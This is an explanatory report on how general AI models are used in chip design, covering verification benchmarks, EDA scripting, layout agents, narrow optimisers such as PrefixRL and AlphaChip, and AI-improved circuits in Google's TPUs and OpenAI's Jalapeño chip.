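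A model can also look for faults by reading the code, without running anything. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that models reviewing code this way seldom miss a fault but often reject correct code. The error rate depends heavily on the model. On the benchmark's cleanest problems, Haiku 5.5 made 6 mistakes in 228 judgements and the older GPT-4.1 mini made 64.

Some of the mistakes concern the same width rules as the adder. GPT-5.4 missed the error in a design where an engineer had tried to store the number 20 in four bits, which turns it into 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected a correct multiplier with 98% confidence, on the grounds that a shifted number would lose its top bits. In fact, the line kept those bits because it assigned the result to eight wires.

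### General and specialised agents on the same task

Researchers have tried both kinds of agent on the task of raising coverage. In *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification*, Patel, Chhabria and Arora (2026) ran the same general model, GPT-5.2, in two harnesses. One was the ordinary Codex agent with some instructions about verification. The other had specialist tools, including a single command that compiled a testbench, simulated it and returned a short list of coverage gaps. Both worked on 19 designs of 101 to 8,580 lines.

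Codex and the specialised agent both reached 100% coverage on 12 of the 13 easier designs. On the six harder designs, the specialised agent's coverage was 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points higher on four and lower on a memory card controller. Its main advantage was that it used 4 to 13 times fewer tokens. Codex used many of its tokens exploring its surroundings and writing its own programs to read the coverage reports.

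The choice of model mattered more on hard designs. In the specialised harness, the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 99.6% on the easier designs, but on a controller for a vehicle network it fell about 30 points short of GPT-5.2. About 90% of the gaps GPT-5.2 left needed a long, exactly timed exchange of messages or the coordinated start-up of several modules. The agent often explained correctly what such a gap required but then failed to write the test. Patel and colleagues measured only whether the inputs reached each part of the design, so their results don't show how many faults either agent would have caught.

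NVIDIA has also tested models with specialised weights. In *GRPO with State Mutations*, Kochar, Pinckney and colleagues (2026) gave models a circuit description and faulty code. Each model wrote a plan for a test to expose the fault, and a general model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, turned the plan into a testbench. The benchmark had 500 designs, with three faulty versions of each.

| Author of the test plan | Kind | Test accepts the correct design | Test also catches the fault |
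| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVIDIA's 7B model, trained on test plans | Specialised | 33.3% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 21.7% | 10.1% |
| ScaleRTL 32B, trained to write RTL | Specialised | 21.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 20.6% | 10.6% |
| The 7B model before training | General | 15.7% | 6.7% |

The small specialised model scored highest, but every score is low. Two thirds or more of the tests rejected a correct design, which mostly suggests that their expected values were wrong. The lead also depends on which model does the second step, writing the testbench from the plan. When Claude wrote the testbench from its own plan, its tests accepted the correct design 30.2% of the time, close to the specialised model's 33.3%. Kochar and colleagues don't report how their model's plans score when Claude writes the testbench, which would be the fairer comparison. The models also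 couldn't run their tests and revise them, unlike the *DVBench* agents.

Some specialised harnesses were built to work around weaknesses that general models no longer have. *HAVEN* (2026) uses language models to read the specification and choose what to test, but writes the UVM code from fixed templates, on the grounds that models get the syntax and timing wrong. All of its testbenches for 19 open-source designs compiled, and they averaged 90.6% code coverage. Half a year later, GPT-6 Astra wrote testbenches that compiled for all 95 *DVBench* designs without using templates.

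Companies are still buying and selling specialised agents. In November 2026, Design & Reuse's *Inside Synopsys' AgentEngineer* described a set of Synopsys agents that can run a multi-step verification job and stop at checkpoints the customer chooses. No published test seems to compare AgentEngineer, or the Cadence agent that NVIDIA uses, with a general agent on the same designs.

### When the circuit and the test share a mistake

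A model that writes both a circuit and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Suppose an engineer asks for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers and saturates, and has unsigned numbers (0 to 255) in mind but doesn't say so. The model assumes signed numbers, builds a circuit that stops at 127, and writes a testbench that expects 127. The wrong circuit then passes every test with complete coverage, and a formal tool can prove that its output never exceeds 127.

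*Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code* (2025) found that most errors in model-written circuits, apart from those caused by gaps in hardware knowledge, come from misreading the specification. Ambiguous wording, tables and timing diagrams all lead to such errors.

*DVBench* provides direct evidence that an agent's tests and reference model can share the same simplifications. GPT-6 Astra's testbench accepted the correct design in 90 cases, but in 26 of those its reference model made wrong predictions when Qian and colleagues supplied their own inputs. The agent had built its tests and reference model on the same incomplete understanding, so the tests never reached the situations where the reference model was wrong. The agent missed these errors even though it could compare its predictions with a correct design.

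Without a correct design to compare against, a mismatch is also hard to interpret. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (2026) points out that when a model writes both the circuit and the reference, a mismatch can come from an error in either. In one case in *VHDLSuite* (2026), a test rejected the circuit because the test's expected value was wrong, and the only substantive change was to correct that constant.

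Tests can be too weak even when people write them. Ghorab and colleagues removed one module at a time from student, hobbyist and professional designs submitted to Tiny Tapeout, a low-cost manufacturing programme, and had models rewrite the missing part. The projects' own tests passed 95% to 97% of the code that compiled. For the best model, Qwen3-Coder, 86.8% of attempts compiled, but equivalence checking showed that only 23.4% of attempts matched the original. Half of the projects had at most one check on an output. Equivalence checking is somewhat unfair to the models, because they had no specification and had to guess from the surrounding code what the missing part did, but the tests still did little to separate good code from bad.

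### Ways to catch a shared mistake

The simplest precaution is to have a model write the tests without seeing the circuit's code. In *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026), the model that writes the tests gets only the specification. It can't copy an error from the code, but the tests and the code can still share the same misreading of the specification.

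Writing the reference model in a different programming language removes a further source of shared error. AutoBench, one of the systems that Xu and colleagues review, writes its checker in Python. Python's whole numbers have no fixed width, so the checker would add 200 and 100 to get 300 and catch the faulty adder. It would still miss the error if the language model had misread the numbers as signed.

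Several models could check each other, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (*NoTB*, 2026) asked four models from different developers for five designs each on the 78 CVDP specification problems, of which 70 could be evaluated. They grouped the designs that behaved alike and measured how often the largest group was right when it included designs from all four models.

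When model-written testbenches were used to decide which designs behaved alike, the result ranged from 43% to 84%, depending on which model wrote them. In one problem, Claude's tests grouped four wrong designs with sixteen correct ones because the tests did not include the input that distinguished them. With equivalence checking, the largest group was right in 18 of 19 cases. In the other case, models from all four developers produced provably identical circuits that were wrong. All four models agreed on only 27% of the problems, leaving the rest for ordinary verification.

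Nineteen cases are too few to give a reliable error rate, and there is reason to expect stronger models to share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), three leading models from different companies judged the quality of answers, a task unrelated to hardware. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A majority vote among copies of a single model, like the one in Kolpona, is presumably even more prone to shared errors.

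Equivalence checking is much stronger when a trusted reference exists. *FormalRTL* (2026) uses a software model of the design to guide the agents that write the circuit, and proves that the circuit matches the model. It has handled designs of more than 1,000 lines, though the circuits usually have worse power, performance and area than engineers' versions. If the software model is wrong about what the design should do, the hardware will have the same error and still pass the proof.

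The same limit applies to formal proofs. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) describes a system that proves each circuit meets a contract, which is a formal statement of what the circuit must do. On benchmark problems whose specification contradicted the tests, none of its designs passed. That is arguably the right result, but it also means that a proof is only as good as its contract, and somebody has to read the contract and decide whether it describes what the customer wanted.

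The remaining check is human review, which Parveen Khurana of Agnisys, a company that sells design software, recommends in Design & Reuse's *AI in Semiconductor Design and Verification*. Khurana wants an engineer to approve every model's output before it moves to the next stage. Engineers can ask the customer which kind of number was meant, and they know things about the product that nobody wrote down. But they can't read thousands of lines of testbench with equal care, and some seem to share the models' misconceptions, since the tutorial on Verilog's width rules gets them wrong. Reviewing a one-page list of assumptions, such as "inputs run from 0 to 255", would probably catch more misreadings than reviewing the code.

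Most companies are still cautious about relying on AI for verification. In Siemens EDA's survey *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of the 604 respondents used some form of AI beyond trials, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as well as language models. Respondents named trust, data and the difficulty of connecting AI to existing tools as the main obstacles, ahead of cost.

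## Can general models run the design software, and can they replace it?

General models can run the design software from start to finish on small chips, but most attempts still produce a layout that fails some requirement. The models call the EDA engines rather than replace them, and this is likely to continue because the engines are exact and need little compute. Narrow optimisers are more vulnerable to replacement. In a few published comparisons, systems built on general models have beaten programs designed for the same task, though nobody seems to have published a direct comparison with PrefixRL or AlphaChip, the best-known narrow optimisers.

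### A script for the adder

The Tcl script below makes Synopsys Design Compiler turn the saturating adder into gates and try to keep its delay under half a nanosecond. Lines that start with `#` are notes for human readers.

```tcl
# The gates that the factory can make
set target_library "gates.db"
set link_library   "* gates.db"

# Read the adder and connect its parts
read_verilog sat_add.v
current_design sat_add
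link

# Longest delay allowed from any input to any output
set_max_delay 0.5 -from [all_inputs] -to [all_outputs]

# Choose the gates, then report and save the result
compile_ultra
report_timing
report_area
write -format verilog -output sat_add_gates.v
```

The file `gates.db` lists the delay, area and power of each gate. The adder has no clock, so `set_max_delay` limits the time from a change at any input to a settled output. `compile_ultra` then searches for gates that meet the limit, and `report_timing` prints the slowest path and its slack.

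The number 0.5 has no unit in the script because the unit comes from the library. Many libraries use nanoseconds, but some use picoseconds, and with one of those the same line sets a limit a thousand times too short. The script would still run, but the report would show the adder missing that limit by a wide margin.

### Why models get the scripts wrong

Each vendor has its own commands. Genus, Cadence's synthesis program, splits the work of `compile_ultra` into `syn_generic`, `syn_map` and `syn_opt`. In Yosys, an engineer can set the delay limit, in picoseconds, as an option of the step that picks the gates. Vendors keep most of their manuals behind customer logins, and chip companies rarely publish their scripts, so general models have been trained on few examples.

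*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 general models could give the exact commands to carry out a step of layout. GPT-5.5 did best, with 45.5% correct for Synopsys IC Compiler II and 42.2% for Cadence Innovus. No model with published parameters scored above 35%.

GPT-5.5 failed 52 of the 90 Innovus tasks, but it chose the wrong command in only four of them. In the other 48, it got an option or a value wrong, or left out a step. For example, it wrote `-report_dir` instead of `-outDir`, and `-ignore_routing_blockage` instead of `-no_routing_blkg`. The invented names are sensible, but the real ones are hard to guess from general principles.

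The models had no manual and couldn't run their commands, so the test mostly measured what they remembered. An agent that chose a wrong option would see an error message and could try again. Retrying works well on the adder, which takes seconds to synthesise. On a large block, one layout run can take many hours, and a valid but poor setting may cause problems only near the end.

Confidentiality also limits what an agent can see. Li and colleagues used a real manufacturing process from the chip maker TSMC, and they could not send its data or the commercial tools' full output to an outside model. A program on their own machines ran the commands and sent the model only selected figures, such as the worst slack, and short descriptions of errors.

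Li and colleagues also conclude that models read reports better than they diagnose problems, but that holds for some of the weaker models and not the leading ones. GPT-5.5 scored 74.6% on reading reports and 73.3% on finding the causes of problems, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better at finding causes than at reading reports.

### From code to finished layout

Researchers have tried to use language models for the scripting since at least 2023, when *ChatEDA* described an agent that split an engineer's request into steps such as synthesis, floorplanning and placement. *Run, Read Back, Refine* (2026) has a general coding agent do this work, and treats scripts as a way to connect closed programs that were not made to work together.

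*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether general coding agents could take PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, all the way from code to GDS, the file format in which a factory receives a layout. The agents had to use commercial tools to synthesise the design, lay it out and make engineering change orders, which are small repairs to a nearly finished layout. Deng and colleagues compared three kinds of agent and four models under two timing targets. They scored the final design, the stages completed, and the quality each agent achieved for the time and money it used.

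Some agents had "skills", written instructions for particular EDA jobs. These helped the agents understand single steps but did not make them finish the whole path reliably. A major cause of failure was Tcl that did not suit the tool, especially commands that depend on its version or mode. Agents that got about equally far differed by a factor of up to 141 in how efficiently they used time and money.

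Skills made a much larger difference in the experiment by Li and colleagues, who had an agent lay out ten designs ranging from 176 gates to about 1.5 million. When it had a search system for the manuals but no skills, the agent failed at the initial set-up on seven designs and didn't build a correct power grid for any of them. With skills, it finished six of the ten with no late signals and no broken layout rules. The three largest designs still had 19 to 125 rule violations, and a small communications circuit missed its timing target by 0.09 nanoseconds.

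These skills included working scripts for this tool and this manufacturing process, along with senior engineers' reasons for each setting. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, which had written only 13.3% of the Innovus scripts correctly by itself, so much of the expertise must have come from the engineers. The result is consistent with the July benchmark if good scripts are necessary but not sufficient. Even the six successes did not reach sign-off, because Li and colleagues left out the check that a layout matches its netlist.

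Later tests are broader, and the scores are low. The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design* reports that the best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, scored 16.6% on a test released in October 2026. The test covers the complete design flow, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). ChipAgents sells agents for chip design, so it gains if customers think the problem is still hard.

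*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tested six agents on 24 digital and 9 analog design tasks, from specification to layout. (Analog circuits, such as amplifiers, work with continuously varying voltages.) Over 396 runs, 25.0% of the digital submissions and 35.2% of the analog ones qualified. Agents often failed to foresee how a change at one stage would affect another, or to repair a fault they had already diagnosed. Some also lost a valid design while trying to improve it. An agent's harness could prevent this by saving each working version, as an engineer would.

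Individual successes are more impressive. *ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turned a written specification into the layout of a small computer system, with a processor, memory and connections to other devices. It had no human help after the start. The agent took 16 sessions and solved 12 recorded problems, from a syntax error in the start-up memory to settings for the final layout checks. The first attempt at routing produced 82,385 violations of the layout rules, and the routing program removed them all in seven rounds.

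The layout has 224,181 gates and passed its checks, but the timing target was easy. The slowest signal arrived almost 24 nanoseconds early in a 40-nanosecond clock cycle. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* describes a faster processor, designed by an agent from the start-up Verkor. The agent took 12 hours and met a 1.48-gigahertz target. Verkor used a 7-nanometre process that exists only as a research model, so no factory could make that layout as it stands. Nobody has manufactured the *ChipOmni* system either.

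### What the engines compute

In each of these projects, the agent decided what to run and conventional programs did the computing.

A simulator stores the value of every signal in a circuit. When an input changes, it recalculates the logic that depends on that input, continues until nothing else changes, and then moves on to the next event. *InCoder-32B* (2026) explains that Verilator, a free simulator, gains speed by translating the RTL into a C++ program. Running that program reproduces the circuit's behaviour tick by tick.

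A timing analyser needs no test inputs. It works through the netlist from the inputs and calculates when each gate's output will settle:

arrival at output = the largest of (arrival at an input + delay from that input)

Suppose an OR gate receives one signal after 0.31 nanoseconds and another after 0.42, and takes 0.06 to respond to either. Its output settles after 0.48 nanoseconds, so if the limit is 0.50, the slack, or spare time, is 0.02. The longest delay on any path, which *VeriLadder* (2026) calls the critical-path delay, limits how fast the clock can run. The timing program visits each gate once, so it doesn't have to list the paths, which can far outnumber the gates. It repeats the calculation for different temperatures, voltages and qualities of silicon. *ChipOmni*'s layout had to pass under nine such conditions.

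A placement program can't route every wire each time it moves a gate, so it estimates a wire's length from the smallest rectangle around the gates that the wire joins:

estimated length = width of the rectangle + height of the rectangle

For gates at (2, 3), (10, 5) and (6, 9), the rectangle is 8 wide and 6 high, so the estimate is 14. Many programs first treat the positions as continuous numbers so they can use calculus to reduce the total length for all gates at once. They then move each gate to the nearest legal place in a row.

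A layout-rule checker checks the finished shapes against the factory's rules, which set the smallest width of a wire, the smallest gap between two wires and many less obvious limits. It measures every shape, compares it with its neighbours and reports the coordinates of each violation.

### Why a model calls an engine

A language model could try to predict what these programs would report, but it would need to be extremely accurate. If a model judged each of the 224,181 gates in *ChipOmni*'s layout correctly 99.99% of the time, it would still make about 22 mistakes, and a single mistake could ruin the chip. The input would also be too long. At 30 tokens a gate, the netlist alone would take up 6.7 million tokens, several times what Nemotron 3 Ultra can process at once, and a leading commercial chip has thousands of times more gates.

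Engines also give repeatable results. Two teams that run the same version of a timing analyser on the same files should get the same slack, which lets a customer, a designer and a factory agree on whether a chip is ready. A language model may give a different answer when asked again. Even if it always gave the same answer, people who disagreed about it would have no calculation to inspect.

A new program also needs the chip factory's approval before a company will risk a set of masks on it. TSMC, for example, certifies particular commercial tools for its processes and supplies rule files for them. Free tools already face this problem in advanced processes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) warns that open design flows such as OpenROAD are no substitute for sign-off, and that regenerating a result is different from showing that it is correct.

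The companies that sell the engines have built their agents around those engines. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that the agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all still depend on older tools. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026) reports that the two companies plan a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate such tools.

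General models are a more serious threat to the engines when they work as programmers. In *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026), an agent changes OpenROAD's source code, compiles it and lays out test circuits. If the wires get longer or the timing gets worse, the agent undoes the change. The modified OpenROAD remains an ordinary program that gives exact and repeatable answers, so the arguments against prediction don't apply to it. The factory would still have to approve it.

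NVIDIA has used agents to write part of a layout-rule checker. Its paper *Configurable Graph-Based Task Solving with the Marco Multi-AI Agent Framework* describes DRC-Coder, which reads a factory's rules, including the drawings, and writes code that tests for violations. The code found every violation in the test layouts for a process below 3 nanometres and raised no false alarms. DRC-Coder took about four minutes per rule, while the work had previously taken weeks.

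### PrefixRL and the shape of an adder

Narrow optimisers are easier for general models to replace than the engines are. An optimiser produces a design, which an engine can check no matter what produced it, so a company can switch to a general model as soon as the model produces better designs.

PrefixRL, the NVIDIA system that designs adders, works on the problem of carries. A bit position creates a carry if both of its inputs are 1, and passes one along if exactly one input is 1. The same two facts can describe a whole group of neighbouring positions. To join a high group H to the low group L beside it, the circuit computes:

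joint group creates a carry = H creates one, or (H passes one along and L creates one)

joint group passes a carry along = H passes it along and L passes it along

Neighbouring groups can be joined in any order, and the order determines the adder's size and speed. A 4-bit adder can join one position at a time, which takes three joins in three steps. It can also join the lower and upper pairs at the same time and then combine the results, which takes four joins but only two steps. For 64 bits, joining one position at a time takes 63 joins in 63 steps, while one standard fast design takes 192 joins in 6 steps. There are far too many designs in between to try them all.

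PrefixRL uses reinforcement learning to search for adder designs. It starts from a valid adder, and each move adds or removes one join. A synthesis program turns the result into gates and measures it. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, the reward is higher for an adder that meets its timing target with less area and power. Over many attempts, the system learns which moves lead to good adders later, even if they make the current one worse.

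Dally calls the structures in the 25% smaller 64-bit adder "bizarre", but they were useful enough to manufacture. NVIDIA said in 2022 that its Hopper processors contained nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits.

### AlphaChip and the placing of blocks

Google's AlphaChip places large blocks, mostly memories, on the silicon. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2021. It divides the area into a grid and places one block at a time, usually the largest first. A neural network takes in the list of connections and the blocks already in place, and gives a probability for each free square. After the last block, a conventional method places the small gates around them, and the system receives one reward:

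reward = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how crowded the gates are, and λ and γ are their weights. Training adjusts the network's probabilities to make layouts with high rewards more likely. Google first trains the network on other blocks, so it is already partly trained when it starts a new one.

Researchers still dispute how good AlphaChip is. In 2023, a team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from what Google had published and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing (an old method that improves a layout by random changes) usually did better. Igor Markov argued that the *Nature* paper had left out important details and made unfair comparisons. Google replied in 2024 that Kahng's team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing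 power and stopped too soon. It also said it had used AlphaChip's layouts in three generations of its own AI processors. That is good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't show that another method would have done worse, and outsiders can't test this because Google's designs are private.

### Narrow optimisers against general models

Li and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct comparison on block placement. They gave a small general model with 8 billion parameters a picture of the layout and a set of written skills. It proposed five placements for each design and could revise each one up to five times after seeing the results. They compared the model with seven placement programs, some of them based on machine learning, on four designs, and with OpenROAD alone on a fifth.

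The general model's placements had the best timing on all four designs. On a processor called Ariane, its slowest signal was 0.08 nanoseconds late, compared with 0.35 nanoseconds for the best specialised program. The combined lateness of its signals was 4 nanoseconds, compared with 245. On the fifth design, the two were about equal. The general model's placements usually produced somewhat larger chips.

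This result is striking for such a small model, but there are reasons for caution. Ariane's power was also 27% below that of the best specialised placement, a surprisingly large change to get from moving blocks, so differences in how the rest of the layout was run may explain part of the gain. The seven programs did not include AlphaChip. The general model also had feedback and expert instructions, so the experiment compares a complete agent with placement programs and does not show that the model itself is better at geometry.

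NVIDIA reports a similar comparison for laying out small reusable cells, the task NVCell performs. A language-model agent replaced the narrow model that had previously sorted each cell's transistors into groups, but a layout program still arranged the transistors and had to keep each group together. On a set of cells for a 2-nanometre process, the agent's groups gave cells up to 19.4% smaller, and 23.5% more of the layouts passed the checks.

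General models can also take over the search for good settings, for which Synopsys and Cadence sell the tools DSO.ai and Cerebrus. *ORFS-agent* (Ghose, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to tune OpenROAD's layout flow. Such flows have thousands of settings, and a small change can have large effects later in the flow. Unlike a conventional tuner, which works only from numbers, a language model can also use information about what each setting is for.

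Other results favour specialisation, at least in the harness around the model. 机器之心 (Synced, 2026) reports that NovaSilicon, a Shanghai start-up, tested its own agents against GPT-6 Astra. On analog layout, its agent scored 0.815 and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.748. On floorplanning, its agent scored about 1.9 times as high as GPT-6 Astra. The company chose the comparison and was raising money at the time. It says its expertise lies in a kit of design knowledge rather than in the language model, so the result provides little evidence about whether specialised weights are better.

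No published test seems to compare a general model with PrefixRL at designing the same adder, although OpenAI says its models have improved circuits in its Jalapeño chip. A fair test would give both the same synthesis program and computing budget. It should also count any search program the general model writes as the model's own work, since writing one may well be how the model would beat PrefixRL.

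In the table below, "does" means that a general model produces the result itself, and "directs" means that it chooses commands and settings for a program that produces the result.

| Design task | General model's part | What else the task depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting the specification | Does | Engineers, to confirm what the customer meant |
| Writing RTL | Does | Simulators and formal tools, to check it |
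| Writing testbenches and assertions | Does, often incompletely | Simulators and formal tools, to run them |
| Simulation | Directs | A simulator |
| Formal proof | Directs, and suggests helper assertions | A solver |
| Synthesis | Directs | A synthesis program |
| Choosing adder structures | Does, in recent projects | A synthesis program; PrefixRL is the narrow alternative |
| Laying out reusable cells | Directs, by grouping transistors | A layout program; NVCell is the narrow alternative |
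| Placing large blocks | Does, in experiments | A layout program; AlphaChip is the narrow alternative |
| Placing gates, building the clock network, routing | Directs | A layout program |
| Tuning layout settings | Does, in experiments | A layout program; DSO.ai and Cerebrus are the narrow alternatives |
| Timing analysis | Directs, and reads the reports | A timing analyser |
| Layout-rule checks | Directs, and can write code for the rules | A rule checker |
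| Certifying sign-off tools | No part | The factory |
| Approving the tape-out | No part | The company's engineers |

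## What have general models contributed to chips that were built?

General models have improved small circuits that Google and OpenAI put into their own AI chips, and AMD has sent designs with similar changes to be manufactured. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, where the changes cut the cell area of two main computing units by an estimated 10% and 13%. In each case, the model rewrote a working circuit to do the same job with less silicon or power. Agents have also designed whole processors from short descriptions, but those from the start-up Verkor have not been sent to be manufactured.

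### AlphaEvolve and Google's TPU

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced an agent that had improved a circuit in Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI processors that Google designs for itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent works. It needs a piece of code and an evaluator, a program that can test and score any version of that code. The system writes a prompt that includes earlier versions, and two Gemini models propose changes. Gemini Flash, the faster model, supplies a wide range of ideas, and Gemini Pro, the stronger one, supplies better ones. The evaluator scores each new version, and a database stores it. An evolutionary algorithm then chooses which versions go into the next prompts, so that one good change can build on another. The models edit the code directly, and the cycle runs by itself.

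AlphaEvolve proposed a rewrite of the Verilog for a TPU circuit that performs matrix multiplication, the operation that accounts for most of the computation in running a language model. Engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit, but the rewrite removed some unnecessary bits.

The saturating adder can show what an unnecessary bit is. Suppose an engineer had given its sum twelve wires:

```verilog
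wire [11:0] sum;
assign sum = a + b;
```

The sum never needs more than nine bits, so the top three wires always carry 0. Declaring nine wires gives the same output from a smaller description. In a case this simple, the synthesis program would remove the constant wires anyway. It is less likely to do so when they are constant because of another part of the design, such as one that limits the size of the values reaching the circuit. Google DeepMind gives no figure for the area or power its change saved, so the gain may have been small.

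Google required the new circuit to pass what it calls robust verification methods, which it doesn't name, to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly. It then integrated the circuit into an upcoming TPU. Equivalence checking would suit this job well, because the old circuit is a trusted reference and the new one only has to match it. Nobody has to interpret a specification, which rules out errors from the model misinterpreting one.

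A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In it, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said the agent had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it straight into the silicon. Removing spare bits is not especially counterintuitive, so Dean may have meant a later circuit.

AlphaEvolve is built on general models, and Google has also used it outside chip design. It improved the scheduling of Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, and sped up part of Gemini's training. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method. On that problem it did better than AlphaTensor, an older DeepMind system specialised in matrix multiplication, whose improvements for 4×4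 matrices applied only in binary arithmetic.

### Jalapeño's multipliers and adders

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is for inference, which means running trained models. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, an established chip company, and published an account of its models' part in the design on 18 November 2026.

OpenAI began using GPT-4o, an older model, on the design in early 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report. That fits OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, which credits earlier generations of models with helping to design the chip and the latest ones with helping to program it. The November report mentions GPT-6 Astra for its work on other processors.

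GPT-4o's changes concerned floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation, so 12 is 1.5 × 2<sup>3</sup> and 3 is 1.5 × 2<sup>1</sup>. To multiply them, a circuit multiplies the leading parts and adds the exponents:

(1.5 × 2<sup>3</sup>) × (1.5 × 2<sup>1</sup>) = 2.25 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 1.125 × 2<sup>5</sup> = 36

The last adjustment brings the leading part back between 1 and 2, and the circuit then rounds it to fit the available bits. Addition is more complicated because the exponents have to match first. To add 12 and 3, the circuit rewrites 3 as 0.375 × 2<sup>3</sup> and gets 1.875 × 2<sup>3</sup>, or 15. Each of these steps takes gates and time, and a designer can overlap, merge or reorder many of them.

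One of the model's redesigns made a multiplier about 15% smaller after synthesis and cut it from two clock cycles to one. Another made an adder about 15% smaller while keeping it at two cycles. A two-cycle unit does part of the work in the first cycle, stores the intermediate result in registers, and finishes in the second.

The multiplier is the more surprising of these results, because a faster circuit usually needs more area. Removing a stage also removes the registers between the stages, which may explain some of the saving in area. But all the logic then has to finish within one clock cycle, so either the original design left part of each cycle unused or the model produced a faster arrangement.

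These circuits are part of two larger units. The vector unit applies the same operation to a long list of numbers. There the model also changed the logic that converts between number formats, and divided the work into stages differently so that the unit had to store fewer intermediate results. The matrix unit computes dot products, which means multiplying numbers in pairs and adding the products, as in 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 26. The model reworked that unit's floating-point circuits and its circuits for dot products of low-precision numbers.

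OpenAI estimates that all the changes together cut standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and about 10% in the matrix unit. This is the total area of the gates and registers that the synthesis program picks from its library. It excludes large memory blocks, so the saving was a smaller percentage of the whole chip's area. OpenAI used the space it saved to fit more computing power into the chip.

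凤凰网 reports that OpenAI confirmed the improvements during bring-up, the testing of the first chips to come back from the factory. These tests can show that the new circuits calculate correctly at the intended speed, but not how much they save, because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the original circuits for comparison. The 13% and 10% are therefore still estimates from design software.

GPT-4o passed only 63% of the short exercises in VerilogEval's second version, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has given a likely explanation for how it could still do this. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he describes taking components that people had already optimised and applying a lot of computing power until the model found its own improvements. He said the model found savings that would have taken human designers weeks to identify.

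With enough attempts, a model can succeed even if it nearly always fails. Suppose that only one attempt in 200 gives a circuit that is both correct and smaller. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 1,000 of them include at least one success is

1 − (199/200)<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99.3%

Software can then pick out the successes by comparing each version with the original and measuring its area. NVIDIA's PrefixRL also tries designs and measures them, but it can only rearrange an adder's carry logic, whereas a language model can rewrite any part of the code.

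### Nine months or sixteen?

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The company believes this was the fastest development of any high-performance custom chip in an advanced process. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give about sixteen months because they count from the hiring of the first team in mid-2024.

Both figures can be right. Sixteen months from mid-2024 ends in about autumn 2025, and nine months before that is early 2025, when OpenAI started using GPT-4o on the design. OpenAI presumably spent the earlier months recruiting people and deciding what kind of chip to build. In June 2026, after tape-out, it was still testing engineering samples in the laboratory. It planned to begin deployment by the end of the year, about two and a half years after the work began.

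According to Roach's *'This is how AI should be used'* (2026), OpenAI cut typical development times in half. Whether that is right depends on when other companies start counting. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the normal time for a leading-edge chip at 18 to 36 months with a team of hundreds. Nine months is half the 18-month minimum, but sixteen months is only slightly below it.

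AI was one of several reasons for the speed. OpenAI credits close work between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's expertise in silicon implementation, and the use of OpenAI's models in parts of the design and optimisation. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, with OpenAI doing the core design. Implementation turns a design written in code into a layout that a factory can make. Language models were weakest at this step, and Broadcom had done it many times before.

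The research firm SemiAnalysis, which tested Jalapeño in OpenAI's laboratory, accepts that AI sped up the design but also credits heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and an exceptionally strong team. The chip's purpose probably helped too. OpenAI designed it from scratch to run language models, so its engineers could leave out features that a graphics processor needs for other customers.

In its June announcement, OpenAI did not say which parts of the design its models had worked on. The November report identifies the arithmetic circuits as one part, but it gives figures for area, not for weeks saved. In August, OpenAI said that AI had shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, but gave no numbers. It also said that the better arithmetic circuits let the team fit in more computing power "on schedule", which is an improvement to the chip rather than to its delivery date.

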